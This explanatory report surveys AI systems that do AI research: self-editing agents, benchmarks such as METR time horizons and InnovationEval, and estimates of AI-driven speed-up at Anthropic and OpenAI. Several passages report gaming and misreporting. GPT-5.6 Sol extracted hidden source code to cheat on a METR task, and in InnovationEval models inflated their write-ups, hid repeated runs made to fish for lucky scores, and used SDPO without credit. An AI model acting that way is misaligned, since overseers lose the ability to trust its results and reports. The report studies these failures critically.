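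Better search rules probably aren't the main reason, since *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites evidence that they add little while the steps remain AIDE's draft, debug and improve. Newer systems change what a step can do. MLEvolve (2026), for example, replaces the tree with a graph so the model can combine ideas from distant branches.

### Evolutionary search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) maintains a population of programs in a database. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system then picks programs from the database and asks language models to modify them. The system compiles and scores the results and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

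If the system kept only the top-scoring programs, the population would soon be near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve counters this by keeping separate subpopulations or by saving the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve that include scheduling jobs in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training a model. AlphaEvolve therefore contributes to AI research mainly by using compute more efficiently. The approach doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

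### Systems that write papers

Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single pipeline for generating ideas, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The first version took each idea through these stages in sequence. The second, from 2025, uses a tree search and keeps a journal to carry lessons from one branch to another, according to *FML-bench* (2026).

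The final product here is a paper. No program can compute how good a paper is, so another language model makes the pipeline's final judgment. In research on similar systems, reviewers have rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human experts, but the advantage shrank once someone carried the ideas out. Common failures in these systems include code that departs from the original plan and agents that declare success too early.

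### Agents that edit their own scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It starts with a simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The system then runs the new version on a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one. Scores dropped twice along the line of versions that led to the best agent.

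Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agent had given itself finer editing tools and had learned to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the improved scaffold, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% in the original scaffold. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, so these scores are no longer notable, but the method still is.

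The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on coding and relies on the fact that improving its scaffold is also coding. An agent that does better on the test should therefore also be better at improving itself. Getting better at poetry wouldn't help an agent improve itself. Even within coding, test scores are an imperfect guide to this ability, and a 2025 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges agents by how well their descendants perform instead of by their own scores.

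Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Hyperagents* by making the improvement procedure editable too. Each hyperagent contains code that does a task and code that decides how to change the agent, and it can rewrite both. On coding, it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. At predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent answered in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 0.59, and the difference between the two systems wasn't statistically significant.

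The transfer experiment is more persuasive. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics were much better than the original at producing agents to grade Olympiad mathematics, a task they hadn't encountered. They had built general aids such as a persistent memory and a way to track performance. But Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish improvement that accelerates itself.

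AIDE's successor, AIDE², applies self-editing to AI research. An inner agent works on research tasks within a fixed budget and sees a public score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the average score on hidden data goes up. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

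Seven successes are weaker evidence than they sound, because keeping the best version so far would have accepted about four rewrites (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2) even if all 100 versions had been equally good and their scores differed only by luck. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. However, luck produces fewer new best scores as a run goes on, and five of the seven successes came at step 28 or later, where luck alone would produce about one. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's product on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection.

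Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. They used the best version from the first half of the run to run the outer loop, and compared it with Weco's product in the same role. The average scores over three runs each were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

The systems differ most in what they leave alone:

| System | What the AI changes | What scores the change | What stays fixed |
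| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoresearch | One training file | Bits per byte after five minutes | Data, time limit, scoring code |
| AIDE | A program for one task | Score on validation data | Search rule |
| AlphaEvolve | A population of programs | The user's evaluator | Evaluator, ranking method |
| The AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and a paper | Experimental results and an AI reviewer | Order of the main stages |
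| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Coding benchmarks | Choice of parents, method of proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | Its own scaffold, including how it proposes changes | Benchmarks in several fields | Scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's scaffold | Hidden scores on research tasks | Outer agent, budget |

In all of these experiments, the language model doing the research keeps the same weights. Autoresearch trains a different, much smaller model. Zhang and Hu's team suggested that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training script, but left this out because training a large model costs too much.

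### How one model can improve the next

A developer can use a current model to improve its successor in several ways. Most change the successor's weights, while others change its speed or only the tools around it.

| Channel | What the current model does | Effect on the successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Finds a better training method | Different weights |
| Training code | Improves the recipe, such as model size and schedule | Different weights |
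| Synthetic data | Writes or selects text and worked solutions | Different weights |
| Grading | Scores answers, or writes the rule that scores them | Different weights |
| Training environments | Builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Different weights |
| Chip-level code | Makes calculations run faster | Cheaper training and use |
| Scaffold | Improves tools, memory and working routine | Same weights, better tools |

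Grading has an especially direct effect because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. One of the hyperagents' tasks was to write a scoring rule for a simulated four-legged robot, which then learned by trial and error. The agents had practised writing rules for walking forward. In the final test, they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, and they nearly always wrote rules that taught it to jump. The human-adapted version often wrote rules that only taught the robot to stand tall.

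Chip-level code consists largely of kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A faster kernel needn't change what a model learns, but it frees time for more training. Ning's agents freed up training time this way on NanoChat, a small language-model project. One agent found that the model was using a slow method for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, and switched it to a faster one. Other agents used the time saved to train on more text. By the end of the run, the model's score on a set of language tests had risen from 0.162 to 0.224.

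These gains came mostly from known techniques. Ning and colleagues say their agents combined and transferred existing methods but proposed nothing as new as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Clark doubts that this matters much because, as Anthropic also says, most progress in AI is incremental.

Scaffold improvements are the quickest to use because they need no training run, and they can carry over to a new model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did. They can also include parts that have no effect. AIDE² added a rule to avoid choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but when Weco's researchers replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

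### Why a good score matters so much

All of these loops make many bad changes and depend on the score to reject them. Across three projects, Ning's agents submitted 1,197 trials. Only 45 were improvements worth keeping, while 592 ran properly but didn't help and 560 crashed or broke a rule. A success rate under 4% is workable as long as the score reliably distinguishes the improvements from the other trials.

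*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes autoresearch's success to a score that is a single, unambiguous number. Recursive says it chose its first tasks because they had clear measures, little random variation and evaluators that it could protect against cheating. Random variation does lasting damage in a loop because a change that scored well by luck becomes the starting point for everything after it. Clark cites easily checked rewards as one reason AI does well at writing kernels.

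The score also has to take little time and computing power to produce. Karpathy suggests testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones on larger models, which works as long as results on small models predict results on large ones. Nobody has a five-minute test for questions such as whether a model will stay honest in unfamiliar situations.

When no automatic score exists, people can try to build one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, where checking should be comparatively easy. The experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it guided the system to valid solutions. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026), Jiang argues that designing the evaluation becomes more important as agents take over the experiments. Jiang's company, Weco, sells such agents, but the AlphaEvolve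 users' experience supports the point.

A language model can also judge the papers. In the hyperagents experiment, the reviewer from the second AI Scientist scored 0.63 at predicting real conference decisions, and the evolved agents had a median score of 0.71. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent could imitate reviewers, who often disagree with one another. A loop that optimised papers for such a judge would produce papers that are likely to be accepted but not necessarily correct.

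## How well does AI do AI research in tests?

The best models of 2026 beat skilled people at research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. They do much worse when they have to decide what to try and which results to trust. Tests differ mainly in how many of these decisions the tester makes for the model, so a score means little without knowing how the test was set up.

### Making training code faster

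With every release, Anthropic tests how much its model can speed up training code. The model has little to decide, because Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

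Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. If a program takes 100 minutes and the best possible rewrite takes 2, the rewrite counts as a 50-fold speed-up. If an engineer had already cut the time to 4 minutes, the same rewrite would count as a twofold speed-up. Wasted hours in a large training run are expensive, so developers have probably already made most of the easy improvements to their real training code. Comparisons between Claude models are more reliable, since all of them face the same test. The human figure is a rougher guide, because a researcher with a month to spend might achieve well over a fourfold speed-up.

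The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, has less waste left to remove. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the contest's records to compare human and AI contributions. In October 2024, people cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, with a new optimiser called Muon (an optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights). Changes from AI systems have cut the time by about 1% each, and it would take 23 of those to equal Muon. But agents can try small changes very quickly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on the same contest.

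Newer models are even better at this work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the evidence came from a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic was able to edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

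METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a better model helps a person. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model, so the study didn't measure how much either one helps compared with working alone.

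### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were about as high as they could go. That limit may be below 100% when a benchmark has faulty questions.

This is useful work that human researchers find tedious. It is a long way from original research, because the paper's authors have already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written working code.

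### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability in human working time. METR collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and has the model attempt them all. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the model has a 50% chance of success when t = h. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and an invented β of 0.8 would succeed at about 75% of 3-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 2 hours or less.

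A 12-hour horizon describes a model's success on one collection of software tasks. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours, or that it can do half of what an employee does in a long day.

Progress on this measure has been very fast. Clark gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

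However, multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR-style data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2023 and 2024 came from models passing through this 2-to-30-minute range. The leading models are now far above that range, so it can't explain the growth in 2026.

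A bigger problem for recent figures is that METR began to run out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software-engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what it could measure. The human times for long tasks are also unreliable, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

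With so few informative tasks, a handful of disputed results can change everything. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
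| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. These tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but most of the human times are again estimates, so a horizon of "a working week" is partly METR's judgement of how long a person would have taken.

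Horizons also seem to be much shorter on everyday work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, all at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates based on a different index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But an error of a few hours in METR's human completion times couldn't produce so large a gap.

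### Choosing the next step

Much of the skill in research lies in small decisions about what to do next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic gave a Claude model only the work up to each moment and had it propose a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

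The judge preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These results don't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the person had made a choice that went badly at every one of the 129 moments tested. A model could win by proposing almost any other sensible step.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

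Ordinary research includes both detours and strong decisions. If a fraction p of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's overall win rate would be roughly 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p). The model would match the researcher, winning 50% of the time, only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. If 10% were detours, it would win about 24% of the time. This calculation is crude, since many decisions are neither detours nor strong, and Anthropic gives the 20% figure for its models in general. But it suggests that letting the model decide everything would have made these sessions worse.

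A model with this record could still be a useful adviser if it could recognise when a session was going wrong. The test doesn't measure that, because Anthropic found the detours in hindsight.

Hindsight may also have distorted the judging, because the judge knew how the person's choice had worked out, while nobody had tried the model's proposal. This hurts the person's rating after a detour and helps it after a strong move, so the true figures may be closer together than 64% and 20%.

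The gain between the two models is more informative than either score, because the selection affected both models in the same way. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and Mythos Preview was its best in April 2026, so the 13-point gain took about five months. With only 129 moments, chance could shift each score by 8 or 9 points.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives the model a much larger problem. The model has to invent a training method as good as one that people have recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Its training data has to be older than the published paper so that it hasn't already seen the method.

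The first method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model gets a single score for a whole attempt. SDPO uses richer feedback, such as an error message. Suppose the model writes a program that crashes because it divides by zero. SDPO gives the same model its attempt and the error message, then recalculates the probability of each token in the attempt. The tokens that caused the error become less probable, and training moves the model towards these new probabilities. The model doesn't have to generate any new attempts for this, which saves compute.

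GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have been copied from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

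Both write-ups made the work sound better than it was, and a manager who read only them would have thought that both projects had succeeded. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model in training. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and they gave hardly any credit to existing work.

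By the time Epoch AI finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several experiments had unpromising results. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

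In those last attempts, the models started with the idea and still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had. This is the most surprising part of the study, because a common view is that models can carry out any idea and lack only good ones. CORE-Bench is easier in this respect because it supplies working code.

InnovationEval has so far used only one target method, from a successful paper. Many researchers spend months on training methods that bring no improvement, and those failures don't become benchmarks. A score of 15% therefore shows that Sol fell well short of a successful human project, but not how it compares with a typical researcher who has the same budget.

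### Running a whole project

In InnovationEval, the models still had a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues ran a test without one, which they call a shadow evaluation. They obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one or two of the paper's authors graded the result as they would a conference submission.

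One project was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was to find a way to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each project, it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

The human researchers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. Before the runs, twelve collaborators on the study gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a "weak accept".

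Most of the collaborators had also wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on technical errors. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. It started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers.

It then abandoned its best hypotheses too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the tables project, it tried a few signals from inside the model, and when none worked, it concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already told the agent that the failure of six hand-made statistics didn't prove its conclusion.

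AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later considered fatal, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agent treated all the complaints as similarly important and usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it needed to run a different experiment. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agent dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and provided code to reproduce every result. The findings may differ because the two studies used different models, or because the NeurIPS projects had no single score to inflate.

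Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the results weren't limited to one model or scaffold. They chose demanding questions, though, and don't know how much of the work at leading companies is that demanding.

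AI looks better at research when judged by blind peer review. Sakana AI submitted three papers from the second AI Scientist to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology got a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language processing, with some human help on the manuscript. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Conference decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The shadow evaluations are more convincing than these acceptances, because the graders had spent months on the same question.

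### Results on the newest models

Models have improved since these projects, but tests from November 2026 still show a milder form of the same weakness. In one task from METR's update, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's staff graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, so a design can apparently pass the bar without being one METR would use. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects that trends on them will remain hard to establish.

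Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article and revised it after about forty comments, but the human writer still thought it would be easier to start again. In November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead its general index of model ability.

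### A lasting limit or a late skill?

Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that more compute and data won't give models good research judgement. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning would need a program that can quickly score the choice of a research direction, and no program can. It may take months to learn whether a choice was right, and even then people may disagree. If that is the obstacle, models could keep improving at speedruns for years while their judgement hardly changed.

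Anthropic thinks it more likely that judgement is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test supports this view, as does METR's higher rating for test design. The shadow evaluations also suggest a way to train judgement. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research better than agents can avoid producing it, their reviews could serve as a score for reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers reviewed were bad, so the reviewers may have recognised bad research or may simply reject everything.

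"Judgement" also covers several failings, and some look easier to fix than others. An agent that leaves half its budget unspent or exceeds a page limit might need only a better scaffold or more practice with long projects, though even this may be harder to fix than it sounds. Kirgis and colleagues told the agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent agreed that it had explored enough, and it still committed itself too early. Recognising that a failed experiment was a poor test of a good idea seems harder still, and it mattered more to the outcome.

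The evidence leans towards gradual improvement, but the trend is based on very few measurements. Epoch AI plans to repeat its tests with other papers and newer models, as do Kirgis and colleagues. If judgement remains a limit, scores on new, unpublished questions should stay low even as time horizons keep doubling.

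## How much does AI speed up research inside AI companies?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI is probably the main cause, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is uncertain and covers one company, but it is the best available. Companies' own published figures are often larger. Most count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, which can grow much faster than research does.

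### Agent use at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per eight-hour workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

Few researchers are probably close to this average, since the 90th-percentile user spends more than ten times as much on agents as the median user. Running time is also a poor measure of output. An agent that runs all afternoon on an approach that fails adds as much to the total as one that runs just as long and finds a serious bug.

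OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the six phases of AI research. Output grew in every phase between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which could understate the agents' influence on planning, because a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence while the code for a minor experiment takes thousands of lines. However, OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

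Researchers at OpenAI now ask their colleagues for less help. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main technical-support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went. This evidence is modest, but unlike the amount of code written, it reflects work that people no longer have to do.

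OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of help, so it is hard to tell how much human time these successes took. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If those were mostly the messier tasks, the success rates are too high.

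### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude now writes more than 80% of it. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, since automatic generators, not people, wrote some of the remaining code. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

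In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

The last condition matters because people use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of an engineer's time, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. Adding up the time saved on every task gives an enormous speed-up, but that total includes a lot of work that people would otherwise have skipped.

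Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and poorly calibrated answers.

### How Anthropic rates automation

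The 26% figure that Anthropic published in September covers all of model development, not just code. It is one of a set of three measurements. The other two cover how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.

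As of August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The increase from 1% to 26% may be so large partly because of where Anthropic set the threshold for counting Claude as leading a task. Suppose that in February Claude could do most of the work on many kinds of task but needed slightly too much direction to count as leading. A modest improvement would then push all of these tasks over the threshold at about the same time, and the figure would rise sharply.

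The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how difficult or important that work is. If Claude leads the 26% that people found easiest, the company may still depend on people for nearly everything that determines how good the next model is.

Another weakness is that one Claude model supplied the evidence about Claude's contribution and another graded it, so both may misjudge the same things. They also worked from written records, which contain a lot about code and messages but much less about what a researcher worked out on a walk or in conversation, and this could make AI's share of the work look larger than it is. The index still has some use despite these problems, because its trend should be more reliable than its level if Anthropic keeps the method fixed, much as with the training-speed test.

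Anthropic measured its research compute for one week in July and found that about 6% went to safety. It cautions that this percentage doesn't represent its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. The share of its researchers who work on safety might be quite different.

### Why activity can outrun progress

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued in October 2025 that people write more code of little value when code takes less effort to produce. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code.

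The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic is a clue that the extra code differs from the old code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. They could write eight times as much only if they had previously spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding.

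That seems too high for most engineers, so they are probably writing more code per project. Some of the extra code may replace other work, as when someone tests five designs instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The rest may not matter much. These two explanations have very different implications for research, and we can't tell them apart from the line count. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of his modelling, though the basic limit follows from the assumption of fixed proportions.

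Code can also pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent that often passed every test on a small set of real software tasks but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a lot since then, and many Anthropic staff now consider Claude's code about as good as their own.

Faster coding also turns other steps into bottlenecks, as happened with code review at Anthropic. The company's employees now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

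Growth in compute makes the figures even harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. They were also using more agents, which may have helped. But OpenAI's compute had grown significantly over the same period, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without the additional agents.

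People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because the developers were using tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that pointed to a real speed-up. But by then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, and they kept tasks they would have hated to do by hand out of the experiment. The experiment therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most and probably underestimated the gain. Experiments like this are still the best alternative to self-reports, which were too high in 2025.

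### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a perfect measure of how much faster people work wouldn't show how much faster research progresses, because research also needs compute. If staff work four times as fast but have the same chips, they can't run four times as many large experiments. Overall progress then speeds up by less than fourfold, and nobody knows by how much less.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a far lower estimate, guessing that progress would double if the staff worked about five times as fast. Redwood also reads a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as implying about eight times. It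 therefore doubts the fourfold figure, because a gain that large would already have sped up overall progress a great deal, and Redwood would then expect very powerful AI much sooner.

The disagreement between fivefold and fortyfold is so large that the survey is almost useless for predicting the pace of progress. Measuring how fast the models are improving would be better.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

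METR tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

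The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

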